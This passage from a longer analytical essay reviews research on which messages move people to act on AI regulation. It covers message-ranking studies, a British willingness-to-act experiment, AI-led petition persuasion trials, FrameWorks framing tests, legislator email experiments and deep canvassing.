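In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This complicates the study's top result, because someone who thinks this way might well choose the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then take an online course instead of writing to her senator.

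There is some evidence on the children theme from what people did without prompting. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with a surge in searches about AI and suicide. The press was then covering the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. This fits the idea that harm to a child can lead people to think about rules. But it is one episode, and some people may have searched for regulation simply because the news stories mentioned it. Trippenbach and colleagues also caution that searches are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

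### A British experiment on willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed to test mobilisation more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants, it argued that the AI safety movement had failed to turn widespread concern into participation, and that almost nobody had studied how to do so. It planned to split about 1,600 participants into eight groups and have different groups consider different AI harms, such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare or existential risk. It would then measure what participants intended to do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

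The experiment that the Lab reported in March 2026 was larger, with 3,467 British adults. The researchers also preregistered it, recording their plans before they collected the data, which left them less freedom to look for a striking result afterwards. Participants read about AI harms, and the Lab measured their willingness to act. In a summary of the results, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

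These scores are better evidence for the order of the themes than for the distance between them. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab gave its strongest theme that value and scaled the others against it, and that 14 does not mean 14% of people were willing to act. The size of the real differences depends on what counts as zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that willingness on a seven-point scale averaged 3.75 among people who had read nothing, 3.80 after reading about extinction and 4.10 after reading about the environment. The increases are 0.05 and 0.35. If the larger one becomes 100, the smaller one becomes 14, so a difference of 0.3 points on the original scale appears as a gap of 86. The true difference may have been much bigger than in this example.

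The petition is stronger evidence that people acted. However, the figure of a quarter covers all participants, whatever they had read, so it cannot be used to rank themes by signatures. It also does not show how much the reading helped, because some people who join a study about AI harms would have signed such a petition anyway. If the Lab kept to eight groups, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in signing rates between two groups could easily be due to chance.

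### Anger, nearness in time and concern for others

The Lab concluded that three things help people move from concern to action: anger, the sense that a harm is arriving now, and concern for other people, especially those they feel responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

The Lab had reason to look for anger, because it had already described anger as a key ingredient of successful movements in a 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, a news site about protest movements. But even if anger predicts action, it may not cause it. Researchers can randomly assign which text people read, but not who gets angry about it. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been quicker to get angry and to sign, in which case making a leaflet angrier would not necessarily bring in more signatures.

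It is also hard to separate the effect of a harm's timing from the effect of its subject. Environmental damage is happening now and extinction is not, but they differ in many other ways, such as how plausible people find them and whether people see an obvious way to respond. A cleaner test would describe the same harm to everyone and change only the date. For instance, it could tell some people that AI will replace most call-centre staff by next year and others that it will do so by 2040.

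Other findings make it plausible that concern for others moves people to act. In a survey for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. reported that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia were each given one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those built on statistics. Both studies measured worry, though, so they don't show whether it leads to action.

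Real cases often combine all three features. The Lab's essay describes Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. His arrest became a rallying point for activists. The story is infuriating, the harm has already happened, and it happened to someone other than the reader. A campaigner can reasonably look for stories like this one without knowing which of those features moves people to act.

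### Why do the two studies disagree about jobs?

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Britain |
| Date | October 2025 | Reported March 2026 |
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| What people did | Picked the best and worst of four short messages, fifteen times | Read about AI harms, reported their willingness to act, and could sign a petition |
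| Environmental theme | None | Scored 100 |
| Jobs | First of six themes | Scored 58 |
| Extinction | Last of six themes | Scored 14, the lowest |

Extinction ranked last in both studies, even though they used different methods in different countries, so the result is less likely to come from a few badly written sentences or a quirk of MaxDiff. A later section covers the dispute over why extinction messages might fail and whether advocates should use them anyway.

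The two studies disagree about jobs partly because they tested different themes. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about the environment, which might have beaten jobs in the United States too. Jobs scored well above extinction in both studies. The British score of 38 for relationships does not contradict the American result for children, because a message about adults who prefer a chatbot to their friends is very different from one about a thirteen-year-old.

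The countries may also differ. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and rising living costs made job losses feel especially close to Americans, but the King's College London survey showed that the British worry about job losses too. In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 people in the United States, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. This suggests that Americans, like the British, care about AI's environmental impact, but the experiment measured opinions, so it does not establish that Americans would act on them.

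The difference in what the two studies measured may matter more than the difference in country. People in the American test judged how compelling a message was, while those in the British one reported how willing they were to act after reading. The focus groups suggest that a message about job losses could be compelling without making people willing to act, if they see losing work as a private problem. Environmental harm is harder to deal with alone. A person can retrain after losing a job but can't fix a local water shortage, and a new data centre gives residents something specific to oppose. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it.

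It also fits an odd result in Stone's British survey, where more people were highly concerned about AI replacing low-paying jobs than about higher energy or water bills. Bills are only one part of environmental harm, so the comparison is rough. Still, an advocate choosing a topic from that survey would probably not have expected the environment to come first in an experiment on willingness to act.

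A climate trial shows that people can be wrong about which messages will move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion that tested adverts on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The adverts used different pictures, and some told people to act while others asked more softly. People had told the researchers that a gentle, polite message would motivate them, according to the London School of Economics article *How climate movements can use social media*. In the trial, direct instructions worked better, and they worked best with a picture of the effects of climate change. The adverts were not about AI, and engaging with one takes little effort. But if people can be that wrong about which tone moves them, they may also be wrong about which topic does.

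The British index only partly avoids this problem, because willingness to act is still self-reported. It probably does better than a MaxDiff ranking, since participants reacted to what they had read instead of comparing messages. The timing of a study can also affect which theme does well, so a ranking from one month may not hold in the next. The Lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, an AI chatbot that people were using to make fake nude images.

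### Changing people's minds and getting them to act

Many tests of campaign messages measure only opinion, on the assumption that a message that changes more minds will also produce more action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults in total. In these experiments, AI did the persuading, mostly on topics other than AI.

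Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on causes such as protecting trees, changing the voting system and restricting facial recognition. They then had a text conversation with an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model tried to persuade most participants to sign, but about a fifth were in a control group and talked with it about something neutral, such as recycling. Anyone who then wanted to sign had to enter their name and email address on a separate web page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

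The conversations made people more likely to sign and to give money. In the first experiment, in September 2025, people in the persuasion groups were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In the second, in March 2026, which used different strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants donated an extra 4.9 percentage points of a bonus payment to the organisation. In the second, they were 6.1 points more likely to send it a small sum that the researchers had set aside for charity.

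Hackenburg and colleagues then compared versions of the conversation. The first experiment had fifteen, made by combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. If people sign because a conversation has changed their minds, the versions that increased support for the petition the most should also have increased signing the most. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

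However, the first experiment has only fifteen data points and the second only eight. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the correlation of about −0.47 to 0.55 in the first and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The true relationship could therefore be moderately or even strongly positive, so we can't conclude that changing minds has nothing to do with getting people to act. Still, the results show that nobody should assume the message with the best opinion scores will collect the most signatures.

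When the researchers told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence about the issue, the conversations were among the most effective at increasing support. Yet in the second experiment, this strategy had the smallest effect on signing of the eight, at 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the strategies freely had the largest effect (23.7 points), followed by helping people make a concrete plan for when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of small commitments (20.6 points). Facts still produced a lot of signatures, so advocates have no reason to drop them, but measuring only opinion would have hidden their low ranking for signing.

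The experiment also tested an appeal to anger. One of the eight strategies was for the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and stories of injustice. Participants were assigned to it at random, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the British finding on anger. The strategy increased signing, but by no more than the plan-making and small-commitment strategies. Because it combined outrage with empathy, the result doesn't isolate the effect of anger. It does suggest that arousing emotion is one of several methods that work about equally well.

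The conversations changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased action mainly among those who had. If AI petitions follow this pattern, a leaflet would add more signatures among worried people than among the less concerned, the opposite of the earlier invented example. Seismic's World Guardians, who are already concerned and often sign petitions, might then be a good audience for a request to act, whereas a campaign to shift public opinion would do better to talk to undecided people.

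If the group with the two leaflets only asks readers whether they support independent testing, it won't learn which leaflet gets more people to act. The leaflet that explains model training might win more agreement while the one about the thirteen-year-old collects more signatures, or the reverse. If the group wants to show a minister that most voters favour the law, it should measure agreement. If it needs 10,000 names, it should put a real petition at the end of each leaflet and count the signatures. Signatures are only a rough guide to whether people will do harder tasks, though. Participants in the first experiment could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

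The eight strategies differed fairly little in their effect on signing, with 7.5 points between the best and the worst. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the choice of technique may matter less than getting people to engage at all. Their participants were paid to take part in the conversation, but a campaign can't count on people staying to listen. Starting from people's concerns could therefore help in an important way that the study didn't test, by getting more people to engage. A parent walking past a stall might stop for a leaflet about children and chatbots but not for one about model evaluations, even if both would work equally well on someone paid to read them. A paid survey cannot measure that difference, but a test more like the Facebook trial could, because the people who saw those adverts were free to scroll past.

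## Does explaining the technology help?

A group that hands out the leaflet about model training assumes that people who understand AI better will be more in favor of testing it. Experiments show that short pieces of information can change what people believe about AI, in one case for several days. But facts about AI's benefits change people's views at least as easily as facts about its risks. None of the main experiments compared an explanation of how AI works with a message about an everyday worry.

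### Do people who know more science like it more?

The argument over the deficit model lasted so long partly because surveys gave conflicting results on whether people who know more about science also approve of it more. To get a clearer answer, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, conducted from 1989 to 2004, in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008). Each survey included a quiz, with true-or-false statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves", and questions about people's attitudes to science in general or to something specific, such as nuclear power or genetically modified (GM) food.

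For each pairing of a quiz with an attitude, the researchers fitted this equation:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The key number, b₁, measures how much more favourable people are when they know more, comparing people of the same gender, age and education. The researchers measured it in standard deviations so that they could average results from different scales. On average, someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. In pairs of otherwise similar people whose quiz scores differed by one standard deviation, the better-informed person would have the more favourable attitude about 52 times in 100.

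The link is tiny, but studies keep finding it. To allow for surveys they might have missed, Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero. The average fell only to 0.05 and remained statistically significant. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive link in all but one of 144 countries.

The kind of knowledge also matters. General scientific knowledge was associated with favourable attitudes to science as a whole (0.14) but had almost no connection with attitudes to GM food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted views on GM food somewhat better (about 0.07, adding the model's coefficients together). By analogy, whether someone knows that lasers use light probably tells us little about their views on AI, and whether they know something about AI might tell us slightly more.

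None of this shows that explaining science makes people like it. People who already like science may learn more of it, and Allum and colleagues deliberately avoided saying which causes which. The surveys also measured approval, which is different from the demand for safety tests that an advocate may want. If the same pattern held for AI, and if knowledge were the cause, teaching people about AI would make them a little warmer towards it. The AI experts in Stanford HAI's figures, who are far more hopeful than the American public, would fit that pattern.

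### The case for explanation

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) makes the most developed argument for explaining AI. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social issues, starts from a complaint that resembles the deficit model, that people don't understand how AI works. But it also looks for the assumptions people already hold, which it calls cultural mindsets. People rely on these without noticing, and they shape what people make of any new fact. Studying mindsets is a way to find out how someone came to oppose a policy, when a poll may show only that she does.

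| Mindset | What people assume | What they then tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI as innovation | Technology makes life easier, so AI is basically good | Harm from systems that score people or make predictions about them for public bodies |
| AI versus humans | AI and people are rivals, and AI will take jobs and make people lazier | How much people decide about what AI does |
| AI as a consumer product | Good AI is a luxury that some people can afford and others can't | Harm to some groups because AI repeats existing biases |
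| Bad actors, not rigged systems | AI is objective, so any harm must come from someone misusing it | The case for regulating the industry |

The leaflet about the thirteen-year-old could go wrong with readers who hold the last mindset, that technology only does harm in the wrong hands. They may feel sorry for the child and decide that her parents should take her phone away. Similarly, people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups treated losing a job to AI as a problem to solve privately. People can worry about a harm without knowing who is responsible for it. An explanation might help them see who is, and this seems a better reason to explain the technology than the idea that knowledge produces agreement.

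FrameWorks paid particular attention to mindsets that get in the way of what experts and advocates want to say, so its list is not a neutral account of public opinion. The list also fits poorly with Stone's finding that most of the British public expected AI to benefit mainly rich people and corporations. People who believed that AI was objective and basically good would be unlikely to say this. FrameWorks notes that everyone holds several mindsets, some of which compete. This is plausible, but it makes the list hard to disprove.

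### How FrameWorks tested its explanations

FrameWorks Institute recommends a one-sentence definition of AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. To choose the definition, it ran a pilot survey of 250 people, who answered the same nine questions about AI before and after reading one of five versions. Their understanding improved on average, although only 21% said it had changed.

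The pilot is weak evidence that explaining the technology helps. Every participant read a definition, so the pilot can't rule out that some of the improvement came from answering the same questions twice. One question asked whether AI "is designed to search for patterns in data", which participants had just read, so agreeing with it shows little more than that they were paying attention.

The main test was stronger. In three online surveys, or waves, the researchers randomly assigned a total of 7,867 American adults to read one short message or none. Each message stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about AI. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and compared each message group with the group that read no message. They also held 100 short interviews, in which people talked about AI before and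 after reading a message, and six group discussions with 36 people in total.

The definition made people more doubtful that AI is always accurate or is developing consciousness. In the group discussions, people who had seen it began to talk about AI as a technology that needs human involvement. But the definition alone did not get across that AI can be biased. People also needed to hear where the data comes from. One of the institute's examples is a system for deciding where to send police patrols. Police have long patrolled areas with many Black residents more heavily, so they have recorded more arrests there. The system learns from those arrests and predicts more crime in the same areas, so police send more patrols there.

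That is an explanation in FrameWorks' sense, because it shows how one thing leads to another instead of just asserting that AI is unfair. Unlike the leaflet's account of model training, it contains almost no computer science and covers something people in those areas may already be angry about.

Results for one metaphor support the same conclusion. Participants who read that AI "echoes" society's biases scored 1.75 percent higher than the control group on believing that biased generative AI (AI that produces text or images) causes harm. Those who read that AI echoes the interests of people in power scored 6.5 percent higher than the control group. The groups were small, so part of the gap between the two versions could be due to chance. Still, the second version named a grievance that many people already hold, much as a concern-led message would.

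### How far to trust the results

FrameWorks Institute dates the three waves to between July 2022 and March 2023, but the same document says testing began in December 2022, so the dates are a little uncertain. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so many participants had probably never used a chatbot. The second round of interviews, in August 2024, is more recent but involved only 50 people.

The researchers called an effect significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, and marginal if it would do so 5% to 10% of the time. They say they don't usually base recommendations on marginal effects, but they did use them to look for patterns. The finding that the word "amplify" helps people see that biased AI can harm people of colour is marginal.

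Some of the published effects may well be flukes. The three waves tested 32 messages and used five sets of questions, so comparing every message with the control group on every set would make 160 comparisons. If no message had any effect, about 8 comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and about 16 would pass the 10% threshold. Each message had only about 225 readers, and the published effects are mostly between 2 and 7 percent. There is more reason to believe the finding that explaining where data comes from helps people see how biased AI can harm people on low incomes and people of colour, because surveys and interviews both support it.

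A bigger limitation for the two leaflets is that the control group read nothing, so the results don't show whether the explanation itself mattered. To test that, the researchers would have needed to compare the leaflets with a message that simply says AI is biased, or one about someone harmed by a biased system. Either message might have changed people's beliefs as much as the leaflets did.

The questionnaires also asked about policies, including a law requiring AI companies to publish two independent audits of their training data, which is close to the law that the leaflets request. But the published graphs cover only beliefs about bias and about AI's need for humans, not support for policies. FrameWorks does report that interviewees who had read about amplification went on to suggest more regulation, training for programmers and media literacy lessons. It is encouraging that they thought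 of regulation themselves, but it would take a survey to show how common this was.

### Should advocates tell people that AI is not conscious?

FrameWorks Institute also recommends adding that AI isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are. In discussions and interviews, some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read this explanation, and began to see AI as something people can control. The institute counts this as a success because, it argues, people can concentrate on what they can change now when existential fears are "pushed to the background".

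A campaigner against biased benefits systems would probably agree, because a meeting that spends its first half hour on killer robots has less time for someone who has wrongly lost her housing support. But a campaigner who believes that takeover is a real danger would be calming people she wants to alarm. The two campaigners could reasonably respond to the same finding in opposite ways.

The statement about consciousness may also be true and still reassure people for a bad reason. People who worry about advanced AI mostly worry about what a very capable system might do in pursuit of a goal, and it doesn't need to feel anything to pursue one. A chess program isn't aware of anything, but it will still beat nearly everyone who plays it. "Humans control AI" has a similar problem. People do choose the data and design the systems, but that doesn't mean they will always be able to stop or correct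 a more capable one, and someone who hears the claim may come away believing that they will.

In FrameWorks's defence, some of its participants were afraid of a machine that becomes conscious and attacks its makers, and it's fair to tell them that current systems work differently from the ones in films. People who think of AI as an unstoppable outside force may also see no point in regulating it. An advocate worried about extinction could try to address this without discussing consciousness, by saying that companies choose what to build and governments can set limits. It's unclear whether this would make people feel able to act without making them less worried.

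### Does the definition still inform people?

AI agents, systems that take actions themselves to carry out tasks, now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Defining AI as software that finds patterns in data is accurate about how these systems learned, but a reader who knew only that would probably imagine a program that sorts records and shows someone the result. She would have little reason to expect that an agent could send an email or delete a file before anyone had checked it.

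FrameWorks Institute accepts that its one-sentence definition leaves out technical detail. It calls the definition a shared starting point to which people can add complexity later, and says it wanted to discuss AI's effects on society, not teach the technology. This defence is reasonable, because the definition was written for people who had just described AI as a sentient being. The definition also suits the systems the institute cares about most, which score people and make predictions about them.

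The defence works less well for some of the longer messages. According to one, AI can create meaningful results only through human design and interpretation. The institute's sample wording also ends with people interpreting the results and using them, a step AI agents often skip. Anyone who learned this explanation first would later have to unlearn part of it.

The scoring is also out of date. The questionnaires treated "AI does not need human input" as a misconception, so a message scored well if it made people disagree with that statement. In 2022, disagreeing probably meant they were better informed. For an agent that works alone for hours, the right answer depends on what counts as input, so an advocate who borrows the institute's messages should check which "misconceptions" those messages correct. An updated definition might say that developers train AI on large amounts of data and that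 some systems can then act on their own. It would need its own test, because it might not calm or interest people in the same way.

### Stories and expert information in legislators' inboxes

FrameWorks compared giving an explanation with giving none. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) compared explanation with stories. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and some just gave background on the think tank, as a control. Each email also emphasised either ethics or competition over technology.

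*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a later article about the experiment, describes some of the emails' content. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. The expert version was more neutral and came with fact sheets. All the emails were sent in late 2021 and invited legislators to a webinar. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link for more material, signed up for the webinar or attended it.

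Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so the gap in percentage points depends on how many offices responded to the control emails. If 10% did, to use an invented figure, engagement would be 13.4% with stories and 12.8% with expert information, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. With about 2,400 offices in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 1.9 points. The result is effectively a tie, and Schiff and Schiff call narratives "just as effective" as expert information. In their later article, they put the increase from stories at 30%, which makes the gap even smaller.

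The tie doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally effective, because a modest difference between them could have gone undetected. It does suggest that an organisation can keep using a good fact sheet, or a good story without statistics. Messages emphasising ethics and those emphasising economics also did equally well. Offices were more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed laws on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and resources.

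However, a click shows only that the email got attention, not that the legislator agreed with it or voted differently. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021), a study of messages about public investment in childcare, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support. The two results can both be true, since a story might get an office to sign up for a webinar without convincing the legislator. The legislators in the AI experiment also received their emails a year before ChatGPT appeared, when messages about AI were more novel.

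Stories may have a larger advantage when the aim is to get ordinary people to act. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) describes an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Some were given information about a major American climate law, and others watched a short fictional story about the campaigning behind it. People's belief that government responds to citizens rose by 0.5 standard deviations with the story and 0.07 with the information. The story also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19% and the number of people looking up climate marches by 54%, while the information alone had no effect on advocacy.

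But the fictional story also had the advantages of being a film and of showing people campaigning, which teaches citizens what they can do more directly than describing a law does. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same lesson, perhaps with a factual account of how campaigners got the law passed. Even so, the result resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that facts from AI petitioners were better at winning support than at collecting signatures.

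### Reading about AI and working for it

Some advocates expect people to form their views of AI mainly by using it, in which case leaflets explaining it would hardly matter. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv that compared the effects of experience and information. They recruited more than 1,500 American workers online in early 2023 and offered them a choice of two small jobs, one of which paid much better. Each worker then learned whether an algorithm or a member of staff had decided which job they would get.

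Every worker read eight comments and rated how positive or negative each one was. Some read experts' views on the effects of AI, either mostly hopeful or mostly critical, while others read about fashion. Several days later, what looked like a different employer asked them whether governments should use algorithms in place of officials for decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should get food stamps and whether to grant parole.

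Working for an algorithm made people less satisfied and reduced their effort, but it had no detectable effect on their views about government, even among workers the algorithm had refused the better-paid job. The comments about AI did change people's views. Sceptics became more supportive after reading hopeful comments, and people who had started out favourable became less so after reading critical ones. Support for letting an algorithm decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building was 12 percentage points higher among people who read hopeful comments, and 8 points lower among those who read critical ones, than among those who read comments about fashion. The comments made little difference to views on parole, where people were especially wary of algorithms from the start.

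This is the best evidence here that information about AI can have a lasting effect, because FrameWorks questioned people straight after they had read its messages. It is weaker evidence that explaining the technology helps, because the comments that King's College London calls "objective information" were experts' predictions and arguments, mostly about what AI might do to people. They were also chosen so that seven of the eight pointed the same way. Among the critical comments, workers most often found those about racial discrimination persuasive, and a campaigner against biased algorithms could open a concern-led leaflet with one of them.

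The workers also had to read carefully, because they were paid to judge the tone of every comment and then had to pick the most persuasive one and explain why. A teacher or the organiser of a public meeting might get that much attention, but someone handing out leaflets won't.

The finding about experience needs similar care. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a large survey of American adults, found that concern about AI was related to whether people had used a chatbot and how much they trusted science. But people choose whether to use a chatbot, so those who do may already have felt differently about AI. Margalit and Raviv avoided this problem by assigning experience at random, but the experience was a job of about eight minutes, which is hardly comparable to using a chatbot every day or losing a career to one. People may also have seen no connection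 between an algorithm that hands out odd jobs and one that decides who gets parole.

### Opponents can explain too

In Margalit and Raviv's experiment, the hopeful comments tended to have a larger effect than the critical ones. This casts doubt on the expectation that better-informed people will want stricter rules. Many of the workers were already wary of letting algorithms make government decisions, so the critical comments may have added little to what they already believed.

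Similarly, in an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues on AI's environmental impact, negative messages raised support for regulation, while positive ones lowered it and made people more optimistic and more willing to subsidise the technology. An advocate who explains how much water a data centre uses can expect a company to explain in response how AI makes power grids more efficient.

The overall story told about AI can also affect opinion. In a nationally representative survey, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a text that presented AI as social progress with one that presented it as a Pandora's box. People who read the progress text were more supportive of AI. Adding pictures, including menacing AIs from films, made no difference. Because the comparison was between the two texts, it doesn't show whether the hopeful one raised support or the alarming one lowered it. The results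 do suggest that a group with little money should work on its wording before paying for frightening illustrations.

The group with the two leaflets could test whether an explanation adds anything once a parent's worry has caught the reader's attention. It could print two versions that both open with the thirteen-year-old. One would go straight to the request for a law. The other would first explain, in two sentences, that companies often test their own chatbots and that the tests can miss behaviour that appears only when people use them. Both would end with the same petition and a question about who should fix the problem. If the longer version leads more readers to name companies or the government instead of parents, and collects at least as many signatures, the explanation is worth including.

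## Do empathy, emotion and the choice of speaker change minds?

Experiments give more support to telling moving stories than to two other common pieces of advice for advocates, listening before talking and finding a speaker the audience trusts. People thought better of someone who listened to them attentively, but they were no easier to persuade. Speakers who shared the audience's age, gender or race were no more persuasive than others. Most of this research concerns immigration, climate change or health, so applying it to AI involves some guesswork.

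### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Much of the case for empathy rests on deep canvassing, a long doorstep conversation in which the canvasser and voter share stories from their own lives and the canvasser never judges what the voter says. Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested it in three field experiments with 6,869 American voters. The conversations were about unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, not AI.

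The canvasser knocks unannounced, then asks what the voter thinks of a policy and what she sees for and against it. In the immigration experiment, canvassers next told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants. They asked the voter about a time when someone had shown her compassion when she needed it. If she said something hostile, they stayed curious and did not object. They hoped she would say in her own words what the stories implied about immigrants. They waited until then to correct common misconceptions, argue for the policy and ask whether the conversation had changed her mind.

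Kalla and Broockman expected this to work because people dislike conceding an argument, which means admitting a mistake and can feel like being manipulated. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can reply that they still compete for jobs. A story is harder to argue with, and someone who doesn't feel judged has less need to defend their view.

In 2018 the researchers randomly assigned voters in Tennessee and California to one of three conversations. The first was the full version. The second kept the arguments and corrections but left out the exchange of stories. The third was a brief chat about something unrelated, which served as the control. The voters then answered surveys over the following months that seemed to have nothing to do with the visit. The researchers reported the results as *d*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard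 deviations:

d = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The full conversation had an effect of 0.08, about the same size as the link between scientific knowledge and attitudes to science, and it lasted at least four months. Strong support rose by 4.7 percentage points for one policy, legal status for people who were brought to the country illegally as children and had finished high school there. These averages include voters who came to the door and then cut the conversation short, so the effect on those who stayed was probably larger. The version without stories had no detectable effect.

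Kalla and Broockman accept that many psychologists would call an effect of 0.08 small, and that a campaign would need a huge number of conversations to shift public opinion. But ordinary canvassing often has no effect. In his Guardian column *Hear This*, Monbiot (2026) cited their earlier estimate that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections have no effect on average, and argued that "Radical Listening" could transform politics.

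We can't tell from the immigration experiment whether listening was what worked, though, because the full conversation added both stories and non-judgmental listening, and it lasted 11 minutes on average, compared with 5 for the short version. In the second experiment, some canvassers showed voters a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet. These canvassers told no stories of their own and did not ask for the voter's. This worked about as well as the full exchange, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a real difference. In the third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories by phone, and the effect fell to 0.04.

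### Separating the story from the listening

Santoro and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separated the two. They arranged video conversations of about ten minutes between 1,485 Americans and trained professional canvassers who were secretly working for the researchers. The subject was again unauthorised immigration. Chance decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. It also decided, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment to the participant's opinions. This produced four groups:

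| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| No attentive listening | A | B |
| Attentive listening | C | D |

If each letter stands for its group's average attitude after the conversation, the story's effect is B − A without attentive listening and D − C with it. Listening makes the story more persuasive only if D − C is larger than B − A.

The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects were still present five weeks after the conversation. People who were listened to thought better of the canvasser and thought harder about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without the listening.

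This is a much better test of listening than the doorstep experiments, but it does not rule out a small benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 370 people, and a simple comparison of groups B and D would have a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of a doorstep conversation in Kalla and Broockman's research. Statistical adjustments can narrow the margin, and Santoro and colleagues describe their experiment as well-powered, so a large benefit is unlikely.

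Empathy can mean that a reader feels for the person in a story, or that she feels the speaker understands her. The evidence that the first kind changes minds is much stronger. A leaflet that tells the story of a thirteen-year-old alone with a chatbot is therefore closer to what worked than one that opens with "We know how worried you must be."

Exchanging personal stories may not work for every AI topic. Kalla and Broockman were unsure whether their method would work on topics such as climate change, where people have few personal stories to share, and they mention a doorstep campaign on abortion in which stories failed to persuade people. Many parents could tell a story about a child and a chatbot, but hardly anyone has one about a company's safety tests.

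### What is listening still good for?

Roni Porat, one of the researchers on the video experiment, said in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that listening has "clear interpersonal value" even if it does less to change minds than people had thought. The most obvious benefit is that the advocate learns something. The scientists in Cumbria could have avoided a failed experiment by listening to farmers about penned sheep. A canvasser who asks parents open questions about AI may discover that they worry less about what a chatbot tells their children than about how many hours the children spend with it.

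Santoro and colleagues' experiment was not designed to detect this benefit, because it randomly assigned who heard the immigrant's story. A real canvasser can listen first and then choose a story that fits. For example, if a retired man mentions a granddaughter who talks to a chatbot every night, the canvasser can tell him a story about chatbots rather than job losses.

Listening might also lead to a second conversation. People who think well of a canvasser may be more willing to open the door next month or come to a meeting, and the canvasser could ask for a signature then. Nobody has shown this for AI campaigns, but a campaign could easily test it by sending the same canvassers back to the same streets and counting how many people agree to talk again.

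An organisation that wants the public to help set its agenda has to listen anyway, whether or not it makes anyone easier to persuade.

### One victim or a million

The experiment mentioned earlier tested emotion with stories about AI itself, and found that stories about a single victim raised concern more than statistics did. It covered risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. The researchers wrote two versions of each story, one about a victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem, and measured participants' concern before and after they read one. The difference between the versions was statistically significant but could still be modest.

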